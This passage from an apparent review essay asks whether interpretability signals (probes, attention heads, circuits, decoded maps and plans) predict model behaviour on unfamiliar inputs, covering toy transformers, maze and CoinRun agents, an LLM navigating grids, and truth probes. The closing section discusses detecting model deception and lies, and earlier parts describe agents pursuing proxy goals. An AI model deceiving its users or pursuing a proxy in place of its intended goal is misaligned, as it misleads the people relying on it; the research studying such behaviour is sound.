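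The relation between difficulty and robustness also reversed on another set of mathematics problems, where harder problems were more often robust. The AUC-ROC was 0.35 on that set, compared with 0.88 on the olympiad problems. Ishraq and colleagues think the relation reversed mainly because different changes to the problems caused the failures in each set. In the olympiad set, the most damaging change was usually a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. In a separate test with such contradictions, one model never pointed them out in 274 attempts. The robustness labels may therefore depend largely on whether a model checks a problem's premises, which the probe wasn't designed to detect.

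Whenever two models had robustness labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. In this sample, robustness seems to depend more on the problem than on how a model solves it. A predictor could therefore do well by identifying fragile problems, without capturing anything about how a particular model reasons.

The team also tested whether the Qwen model uses the direction that its probe reads. Pushing activations along that direction at one layer changed the probe's estimate in later layers, but not how long the model reasoned. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might have changed the reasoning length.

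Ishraq and colleagues also found a flaw in the organisers' probe. Its accuracy of about 58 per cent came from the best layer, which was chosen after all the layers had been scored. The average over layers was 50.1 per cent, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2 per cent. The team had a similar difficulty with its own methods. The method that did best in its tests, which used the probabilities of the least expected words in a problem, had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 there but was right on only 4 of the 14 hidden cases.

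## Can an internal pattern predict behaviour that it does not cause?

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Similarly, training a neural network might produce both a way of answering and a visible pattern in the activations. The pattern would then help predict the answers even if the network didn't use it. Huang and colleagues doubt this, writing that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour.

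Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a study they have since revised, describe an apparent counterexample. (This Li is not the one who led the Othello study.)

### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all the training examples. The counting rule calls a string true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Both depend on the depth after each symbol:

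d(j) = opening parentheses up to symbol j − closing parentheses up to symbol j

The counting rule requires only that the depth ends at 0. The nesting rule also requires that it never falls below 0.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false |

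In the last string, the third symbol closes a pair that was never opened. The final symbol brings the depth back to 0, so the counts match even though the nesting is wrong. The training data contained only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree. A model could therefore learn either rule and make no mistakes, as with "get the coin" and "go to the end". The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 strings like the last one.

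The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. All of them labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, while 28 answered "false" at least 90 per cent of the time, as the nesting rule mostly requires. Only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could shift a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

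### What the attention heads revealed

Each model gives its answer at a marker that ends the string. An attention head at that marker assigns a weight to each earlier symbol, which determines how much the head takes from it. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated violations, the symbols at which the depth is below 0, from all the others. A head does this on a given string if there is some threshold t such that

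weight on symbol j ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0

or such that the same holds with d(j) ≥ 0. They called a head hierarchical if it passed this test on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol.

Familiar strings can also contain violations, as long as their numbers of opening and closing brackets differ. For example, `())(((` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and is false under both rules. A violation-detecting head gives the most weight to the third symbol, where the depth is negative. A sign-matching head attends to violations only if the last symbol is one, so here it gives more weight to the other five symbols. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent had both.

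A model that only counts does not need to track the depth at each symbol. Li and colleagues therefore expected models that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head did so, meaning that they answered "false" to more than half of the new strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule had none.

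The researchers also made forecasts for models they had set aside. The table gives the AUC-ROC, first for models set aside at random and then for groups that shared a number of layers and a weight decay strength not found in the remaining models.

| Basis of the forecast | Random models | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
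| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models set aside at random, the training settings alone gave the best forecast, and these can be known without looking inside the model. The one-layer models, which never had hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule, also raise all three scores in that column. Attention was more useful when the settings were new, because the settings then predicted little better than guessing.

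The general statistics include the largest single weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of a string. They don't involve depth, yet they predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did. So the experiment is stronger evidence that attention contains predictive information than that using this information requires understanding the heads. But a classifier has to learn what the statistics indicate from other models whose answers to new strings are already known, while someone who understands the heads can say in advance which rule the heads indicate.

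### Forming questions in English

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers, with six layers and about 19 million parameters each, that turn statements into yes/no questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce a question that begins with "Does". It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two were the same word in the familiar sentences.

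The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 models handled familiar sentences perfectly and had the same training settings, so any differences on new sentences came essentially from random variation in training.

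Li and colleagues searched the first three layers for attention heads that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 models. Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and these models made up 85 per cent of all the models that did so. The AUC-ROC on held-out models was 0.76.

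These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time, and predicting from the heads would have been right about 72 per cent, a modest gain. The heads' label is also less certain than in the first experiment. The main clause's auxiliary always came first in familiar sentences, so a head that attended to it there could just as well have been detecting the first auxiliary.

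### Supporting a rule and suppressing it

To find out whether the parenthesis models relied on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. This doesn't make the nesting rule impossible to compute. If an opening parenthesis counts as 1 and a closing one as −1, a head that attends equally to the first j symbols computes

average = d(j) / j

which is negative exactly when the depth is. A later layer could then check whether any symbol had a negative value.

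The effect of this ablation on the new strings depended on the type of head. In models whose heads detected violations on those strings, ablation made the answers fit the nesting rule less well, so attention had been moving the answers toward the rule. In models with sign-matching heads, ablation made the answers fit better, so attention had been moving them away from the rule, even though these heads correlated with nesting about as strongly as the violation-detecting heads did. Flattening every head at once can't show which one is responsible, so the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. The effects were smaller but went in the same directions.

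For the ablation, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but the forecasts used the heads' behaviour on familiar ones. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. So they didn't show that the heads used in the forecasts generally suppressed the rule they predicted.

In the question-forming models, the selected heads predicted use of the main-clause rule to some extent, but ablating them changed its average use by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore describe the suppression in the parenthesis models as a "proof of existence" rather than a general result. They ablated all the selected heads in a model together, but heads outside that group could still have compensated.

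Ablation results can also depend on the test strings. In the parenthesis models, flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a per cent on average, but it often had large effects on new ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

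### Changes that familiar strings did not reveal

Some heads also behaved differently on the new strings. All of those strings end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head should attend more to the symbols that aren't violations. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to the violations instead, while none of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch. These switches may partly explain why the ablation results changed when the researchers sorted the heads differently.

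A description of a head can therefore be accurate on every familiar string but wrong on the new ones, even when the forecast for the whole model is right. Li and colleagues think this makes it hard to describe any single component in a way that still applies to unfamiliar data.

In another failure, eighteen one-layer models followed a rule only on new strings. They answered "true" if a string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" if it began with a closing one, so they accepted `())(` and rejected `)()(`, although both have matching counts and bad nesting. This rule would mislabel half of the false examples in the familiar data, where the models were at least 99 per cent accurate, so they must have been doing something else there. On the new strings they scored about 55 per cent by the nesting rule, because about 55 per cent of those strings begin with a closing parenthesis. Someone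 who saw only that score might have thought that the models mixed counting with nesting.

Li and colleagues believe this behaviour comes from a leftover circuit. Many one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of judging new strings by the first symbol, and the models that stayed in it had all trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network doesn't need. Finding no hierarchical head in a one-layer model correctly suggests that the model won't follow the nesting rule, but it doesn't suggest that the model will follow a third rule nobody had in mind. Li and colleagues discovered that rule by looking at the models' answers to new strings.

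### Prediction without a true mechanism

Researchers often want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes the causes at work in the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is not faithful. They defend it by appealing to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks. Instrumentalists hold that the aim of science is to predict what we can observe, so a quark may be no more than a convenient variable. On the instrumentalist view, researchers can treat "this model has hierarchical structure" as part of a useful theory of its behaviour without claiming to have found a hierarchical mechanism.

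The same group had already argued in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) that intervention isn't the only basis for explaining what a model does. Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies, from which geneticists learn a good deal without altering any genes. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, and ablating a head may do the same in a network.

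They also distinguish between control and simulation. A reliable sign of which algorithm a model has learned is enough to anticipate its behaviour, but changing that behaviour requires a part that produces it.

This seems right, but only while the sign stays reliable. We trust a barometer because we know why its needle and the weather change together, and we would stop trusting it if someone had moved the needle by hand. Li and colleagues don't know why sign-matching heads accompany the nesting rule. They conjecture that the heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that the heads malfunction on new strings. Until someone finds out, it is hard to say which changes in training would break the connection. For example, a developer who rewarded models for having hierarchical heads might get the heads without the rule. An instrumentalist can ignore the mechanism when making a forecast,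 but needs some account of it to judge when the forecast will hold.

Lee and colleagues hold that scientific claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention, as an interpretability method, as failing all three standards. They draw on critics who complain that pictures of attention give researchers intuitions without putting any claim to a test it could fail. That complaint doesn't fit this experiment, because Li and colleagues stated a numerical test for the heads and used it to forecast the behaviour of models they had set aside, and the forecast could have been wrong. The complaint applies better to how researchers often use attention than to attention itself.

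### From many small models to one large model

Li and colleagues needed to check many models' answers on new strings to discover that hierarchical heads are associated with the nesting rule. Someone deciding whether to rely on one large model doesn't have 269 others like it, and training them would cost too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their task is artificial, and that random variation and single heads may matter less in larger models.

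One way round this is to compare existing language models. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy was 87.4 per cent on sums written in digits, such as 44 + 22. When the same sums were written in words, the median fell to 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian.

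For each format, the researchers estimated which 1 per cent of a model's perceptron neurons did most to make it prefer its answer to "44 + 22" over its answer to "44 − 22". They used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They then compared the neurons for digits with those for words:

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

The average overlap for English was 0.145, which means about 25 of every 100 neurons in one set were also in the other. Models with more overlap were more accurate on sums in English words (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish words (0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which wasn't statistically significant. There were only 13 models, and they varied widely in size, so something else could explain these correlations, such as larger models being better at most things.

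But de Varda and colleagues also predicted which sums a given model would get right, which differences in model size can't explain. They measured how strongly each sum in words engaged the neurons for digits. In 12 of the 13 models, English sums that the model got right engaged these neurons significantly more than those it got wrong. The answer was almost always wrong when engagement was low, but the model still often failed when it was high, so the measure predicted failure better than success. In one Llama model, uncertainty about the next word explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the neurons did for English sums (11.9 per cent against 11.0), and much more for Spanish sums (20.4 against 5.3).

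A similar comparison of image classifiers appears in Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* For each class of object, such as dogs, they extracted the part of the network that produces the classification and compared these circuits across different styles of picture:

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

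Banerjee and colleagues score a network by how much more similar its circuits are for the same animal in different styles than for different animals. If its circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for different animals have a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.5. Across 48 networks, ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles. The best of three measures that compare activations reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues argue that two networks can compute nearly the same activations in different ways. They prove that their ranking becomes correct as they sample more styles, but the proof assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores on average. They checked this assumption only in experiments, so it could fail for other kinds of networks.

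Results for single large models are less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. They used an automated system to find odd behaviours in a model's ordinary responses, change the prompt in various ways, and measure how often each behaviour still occurred. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding mistake, apparently because some parameter names were misleading, and the edit renamed those parameters.

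A second AI model then read the original exchange and estimated the chance that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. For both models whose behaviour it had to predict, it did no better when it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or either of two tools that describe activations in words. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other, so the predictor had to guess the cause from what appeared together. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and a reader could often see both the behaviour and its likely cause in the exchange, so the tools might be more useful when the text makes these less obvious.

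### Different predictions from different samples

Huang and colleagues found that activations with a causal role gave the best forecasts on altered prompts, while Li and colleagues found that patterns with no causal role, or even the opposite one, also gave useful forecasts. These findings are compatible because the two groups predicted different things from different samples.

| Study | What differs between cases | What the researchers predict |
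|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | the model | which rule it follows on new strings |
| Banerjee and colleagues | the model | its rank in accuracy on new styles of picture |
| Huang and colleagues | the prompt | whether one model's answer is right |
| de Varda and colleagues | the model, then the sum | a model's accuracy, then whether one answer is right |

A given model either has a hierarchical head or doesn't, whatever string it receives. Knowing whether it has one can help to distinguish models that nest from models that count, but not one model's right answers from its wrong ones. A predictor based on the head's presence would give all of that model's answers the same score, so its AUC-ROC would be 0.5.

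Predicting single answers requires something that changes from prompt to prompt. Many activations do, and on familiar prompts many of them happen to correlate with correct answers. Altering the prompt can break these accidental correlations, but an activation that later layers use to produce the answer is more likely to stay correlated with it. Across training runs, however, a pattern and a rule can correlate because the same training produced both, whether or not the pattern contributes to any answer.

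Huang and colleagues' claim that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour is therefore too strong if "behaviour" includes which rule a model has learned. Li and colleagues showed that a pattern can help predict behaviour it doesn't cause, but they didn't compare their forecasts with forecasts from a causal analysis of the same models, which leaves open whether a causal measure would have done better.

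The olympiad competition combines the two kinds of sample. Štefánik and colleagues planned to label about 1,200 training cases by pairing 150 problems with at least eight models. An entrant could therefore do well by recognising fragile problems or generally robust models, again without evidence about how a particular model handles a particular problem.

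## Do an agent's internal maps and plans predict its actions?

An agent acts repeatedly in an environment that its actions change. Each action depends on the agent's goal and on its information about where things are, which philosophers call desire and belief. A researcher who finds only one of these inside a network can easily predict the wrong action.

### A sensible step in the wrong direction

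Suppose an agent (A) has to reach a goal (G) in as few steps as possible without going through walls (#). The agent's map lacks one of the walls.

```
Real grid      Agent's map
.  .  G        .  .  G
.  #  #        .  #  .
.  A  .        .  A  .
```

In the real grid, the shortest route takes five steps and begins to the left. The agent's map shows a three-step route that begins to the right, so the agent steps right, into a dead end. Someone who knew the goal and looked at the real grid would have predicted a step to the left. Reading the map without knowing the goal wouldn't have helped much either, since an agent with a different goal, such as the bottom left corner, would go left on either grid.

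The same problem affects inferences from actions to goals. An observer who saw the step to the right and assumed that the map was correct would conclude that the agent wasn't heading for G. The action depends on both unknowns:

action = the step that brings the agent closest to [goal] according to [map]

### Decoding a map from a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for maps and plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a full grid as text, including the walls, with one token for each cell. It reasoned in writing, chose one move, and then repeated this with the updated grid. The grids were between 7 and 15 cells wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

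To decode a map, the researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning began. These tokens are part of the fixed chat format, so any information about the grid must have come from earlier positions. A probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell gives a complete map.

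A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On grids 11 cells wide, it classified 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The better probe recognised the goal's cell in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but its maps were blurred. It also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal and often missed walls. The cell it rated most likely to contain the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

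The probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's information around the next move. But the model can still attend to the grid's tokens, so a poorer map at these few positions needn't mean that it has lost track of the grid.

The researchers then worked out the optimal moves at each step, both on the map decoded before reasoning and on the real grid. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 per cent on the real grid, so the decoded map fitted the moves slightly worse than the grid, which can be read directly from the prompt. But of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, like the step to the right in the example. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come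 from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The opposite mismatch was also common. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how often a move fitted only one of the two:

| Width of grid | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the real grid |
|---|---|---|
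| 7 cells | 1% of moves | 9% of moves |
| 15 cells | 13% of moves | 13% of moves |

On small grids, the real grid predicted the model's actions clearly better than the decoded map did, but on the largest grids the two did about equally well.

Even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look sensible. The decoded map could account for 37.4 per cent of wrong moves in mazes. The share was highest, at 88.4 per cent, in nearly open grids, where moving the goal by a cell or two can easily turn a wrong move into a right one. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that contain the same amount of random error would show how much of this is chance. When the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more of the model's moves counted as optimal than on the real grid. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, but allowing more candidates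 also makes the test easier to pass.

### Decoding a plan

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from activations at three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right in 41.5 per cent of cases from activations recorded before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from those recorded after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing, and did slightly worse after reasoning.

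The activations thus contain some information about later moves, but it is unclear whether they contain a plan. The model chose each later move in a new round of reasoning, so the decoder may have detected where the route was likely to lead rather than a sequence the model had already chosen. Assuming that the model would move optimally predicted its next move better than the decoder did. That assumption held for about 87 per cent of moves, but the comparison slightly favours it, because several moves may be optimal and the decoder had to name the one the model made.

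The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They patched in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the best move was different. Patching any one of three layers changed none of 456 moves. Patching all the layers together, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer, did change the move. But replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model another grid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model relies on the map the probe recovered, which for now is best described as decodable information.

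Even an accurate map wouldn't have been enough to predict the model's actions. In one test, a grid contained a key but no locked door, so the key was useless. The model was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but it collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone relying on the goal stated in the prompt wouldn't have expected these detours.

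### Two earlier networks

Researchers had already changed the behaviour of smaller networks by editing a single layer. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that played CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level. They identified visual features in a middle layer and estimated how much each one affected the critic's prediction of success. In general, coins raised this prediction, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

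The network failed about one level in 200, and the researchers went through some of the failures frame by frame. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the network had no memory of what it had seen a moment before. They also found errors in the network's features. For instance, a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall registered as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent.

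These explanations are of things that had already happened. Hilton and colleagues also tested a prediction by editing the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. If they had identified the feature correctly, the agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. After the edit, buzzsaws ended 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while other failures hardly changed.

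But the analysis had missed part of how the network detects buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited network must still have been detecting many. Further edits never removed more than about half of its ability to detect them without damaging its other abilities.

The coin was a bigger problem, because the agent ran past it when Langosco and colleagues later tested the same network on levels where the coin had been moved. Anyone who had seen coins raise the estimate might have expected the agent to go after them. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the estimate. They had also conjectured that networks form interpretable features only when their training data are varied enough.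 The training levels varied a great deal in layout, but the coin was always at the end.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Predictions of which it would do, based on three distances in the maze, including that from the cheese to the corner, were right in 82.4 per cent of cases. Always predicting the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

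The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. High values in eleven of these channels marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one activation in one of the eleven channels to a high value and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The agent then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The researchers tested what the eleven channels contribute by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. They then looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely move there changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the route mainly, but not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

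The edits couldn't send the agent everywhere, and places far from the path to the corner were hard to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in other ways. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the agent less likely to go for it, but adding that difference had no effect. Some of the same researchers later steered language models by adding differences between activations.

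Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representing a goal. They could equally be part of a map, since they mark where the cheese is. The map reading seems to fit the results better, because the agent sometimes ignored the marked place just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Another part of the network probably determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner in a given maze. The distinction hardly matters for redirecting the agent, but it matters for predicting its route, because the channels show where the cheese is without showing whether the agent will go there.

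### What behaviour alone can settle

Without access to a network's internals, an observer has to extrapolate from what the agent has done before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far this can go. They make four main assumptions:

- the agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what in its surroundings;
- in familiar surroundings, this model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision;
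- the agent makes the decision that its model rates best on average;
- the observer can see how good each result was for the agent.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Of the patients it has treated, 40 per cent had a particular blood pressure. Y works for all of these patients and X for half. Doctors now want to use the system for people taking a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it choose?

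Treatment Y looks like the obvious answer. But the other 60 per cent of patients used to have a different level, and nobody has seen how either treatment works on such people once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The system's model could predict anything for them, from no successes to nothing but successes. For each treatment, this gives

lowest success rate = P(that level and success)

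highest success rate = P(that level and success) + P(another level)

The possible success rates are 40 to 100 per cent for Y and 20 to 80 per cent for X. X's highest rate is above Y's lowest, so an observer can't rule out X. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the success rates with the new drug are 20 per cent for X and 80 per cent for Y, so the system would choose Y. In the other, they are 80 per cent for X and 40 per cent for Y, so it would choose X.

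Suppose that 90 per cent of the earlier patients had that level of blood pressure, and that each treatment worked as well for them as it did overall. The ranges would be 90 to 100 per cent for Y and 45 to 55 per cent for X, and the observer could be certain that the agent would choose Y. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide when the new circumstances closely resemble ones that were common before. Watching the agent in several different environments also narrows the ranges. But if the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they have seen.

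These assumptions are strong, and relaxing them widens the ranges. The last assumption fails if the agent is pursuing a proxy for the result that the observer measures, as when a CoinRun agent is rewarded for collecting coins but heads to the right. The observer can still make some predictions if they know how closely the proxy and the measured result were correlated in familiar surroundings. Without any such knowledge, they can infer nothing from past behaviour about the agent's choices in new surroundings.

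Bellot and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to our not knowing the agent's internal mechanisms. If we knew which of the two medical models the system had learned, we would know which treatment it will choose. They show that the ranges narrow even if we know only part of the causal structure of the agent's model, such as which variables have no hidden common cause.

Their theorems don't show that interpretability can supply this knowledge. The map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B represents where things are now, whereas the medical case requires knowing what the system would expect if something changed. The ranges are also worst cases, because they allow for any model that fits the data, however contrived, and training may favour some models over others. The results therefore give only limited support to Sharkey and colleagues' view that accurate prediction in new situations is arguably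 impossible without understanding the internals, and under the theorems' assumptions behaviour alone is sometimes enough.

### Is there a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find an agent's goal by looking inside it. In their example, a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, or it may only want to stop being hungry. All these descriptions fit the run, and we could keep making finer distinctions. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well some formal description fits an agent, and don't reveal an objective property of the agent.

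They also object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They add that a goal can depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whatever she calls it. Rajcic and Søgaard don't use Frege's terms, but we could interpret this as the claim that a system's internals contain at most the sense of its goal and not the reference. The sense may be just what we need for prediction. If the mouse is looking for something yellow, knowing this will help us predict what it does when it comes across a lemon.

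To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals aren't directly encoded. That inference seems too strong. A network's weights determine its outputs, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, their weights must differ in a way the classifiers failed to detect. The experiment also differs from the maze and grid studies, which used activations rather than weights.

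A more serious difficulty comes from research on mice that Rajcic and Søgaard cite, in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task rather than a particular goal. An agent that worked this way could reach its goals reliably, but a search for an internal state that represents the goal would find nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, which doesn't require specifying the goal. But a simulation only provides more evidence about behaviour, so the limits that Bellot and colleagues describe apply wherever real use differs from the simulation.

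Researchers who look for goals can reply that they need only a description that predicts well in the circumstances they care about, not the one true description. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this if researchers state their assumptions and use the methods only in suitable settings. For the maze network, a useful description would include the agent's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner, and the distances that determine which one it follows. It could leave open whether the eleven channels track only cheese or anything that looks like it, until someone puts a similar-looking object in the maze.

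## Do internal signs of truth and deception predict what a model will say?

A language model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, playing a role or trying to mislead someone. The answer can be worded the same way in each case, so researchers have looked for differences in the model's activations. If they could read there what the model represents as true, they might be able to predict when its answer will contradict it.

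Predicting what a model will say takes more than finding which concepts are active in it. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show what attitude the system takes to it, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. A thermostat in a cold room represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Someone who found only "70 degrees" inside the thermostat and mistook it for the current temperature would expect the heating to stay off.

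A direction that separates lies from honest answers in one experiment is similarly ambiguous. It might also score highly when deception is the topic, as when the model summarises a report on fraud, or part of a role, as when it writes dialogue for a con artist. It could also score highly when the model considers lying and decides not to. None of these cases involves an intention to make the user believe something false, which is what a deception detector should find.

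### Learning truth from labelled sentences

Truth probes are meant to detect something like belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the two main methods then used to train them. One uses 6,084 statements on six topics, about half true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and half false ("Rome is the name of a country"). Researchers train an ordinary probe on a late layer's activations near the end of each statement, then test it on a topic left out of training.

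On a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, these probes were right about 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the topic and layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained without negations got 37 to 41 per cent of negated scientific facts right, which is worse than guessing, as we might expect if the probes partly ignored the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 per cent.

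The other method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to reduce

loss = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to recognise negation. At one of these, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

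The model was an early one, and better training data might well fix the problem with negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that doesn't depend on these results. A probe learns to predict the label, and people can reliably label only statements whose truth they know. For those statements, "true" almost always coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "accepted by scientists". Training a probe without labels doesn't help, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. These properties differ when most people are wrong, which is when a truth probe would be most useful.

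Some statements, such as "France is hexagonal", cannot be clearly labeled true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

Even an accurate probe might not predict what a model says. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about whether a share price will rise. The forecaster can always predict correctly by reversing the uncle's advice. But the uncle buys shares based on his own opinion, so the forecaster's predictions don't show what the uncle will buy.

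### Feedback from someone who doesn't know the answer

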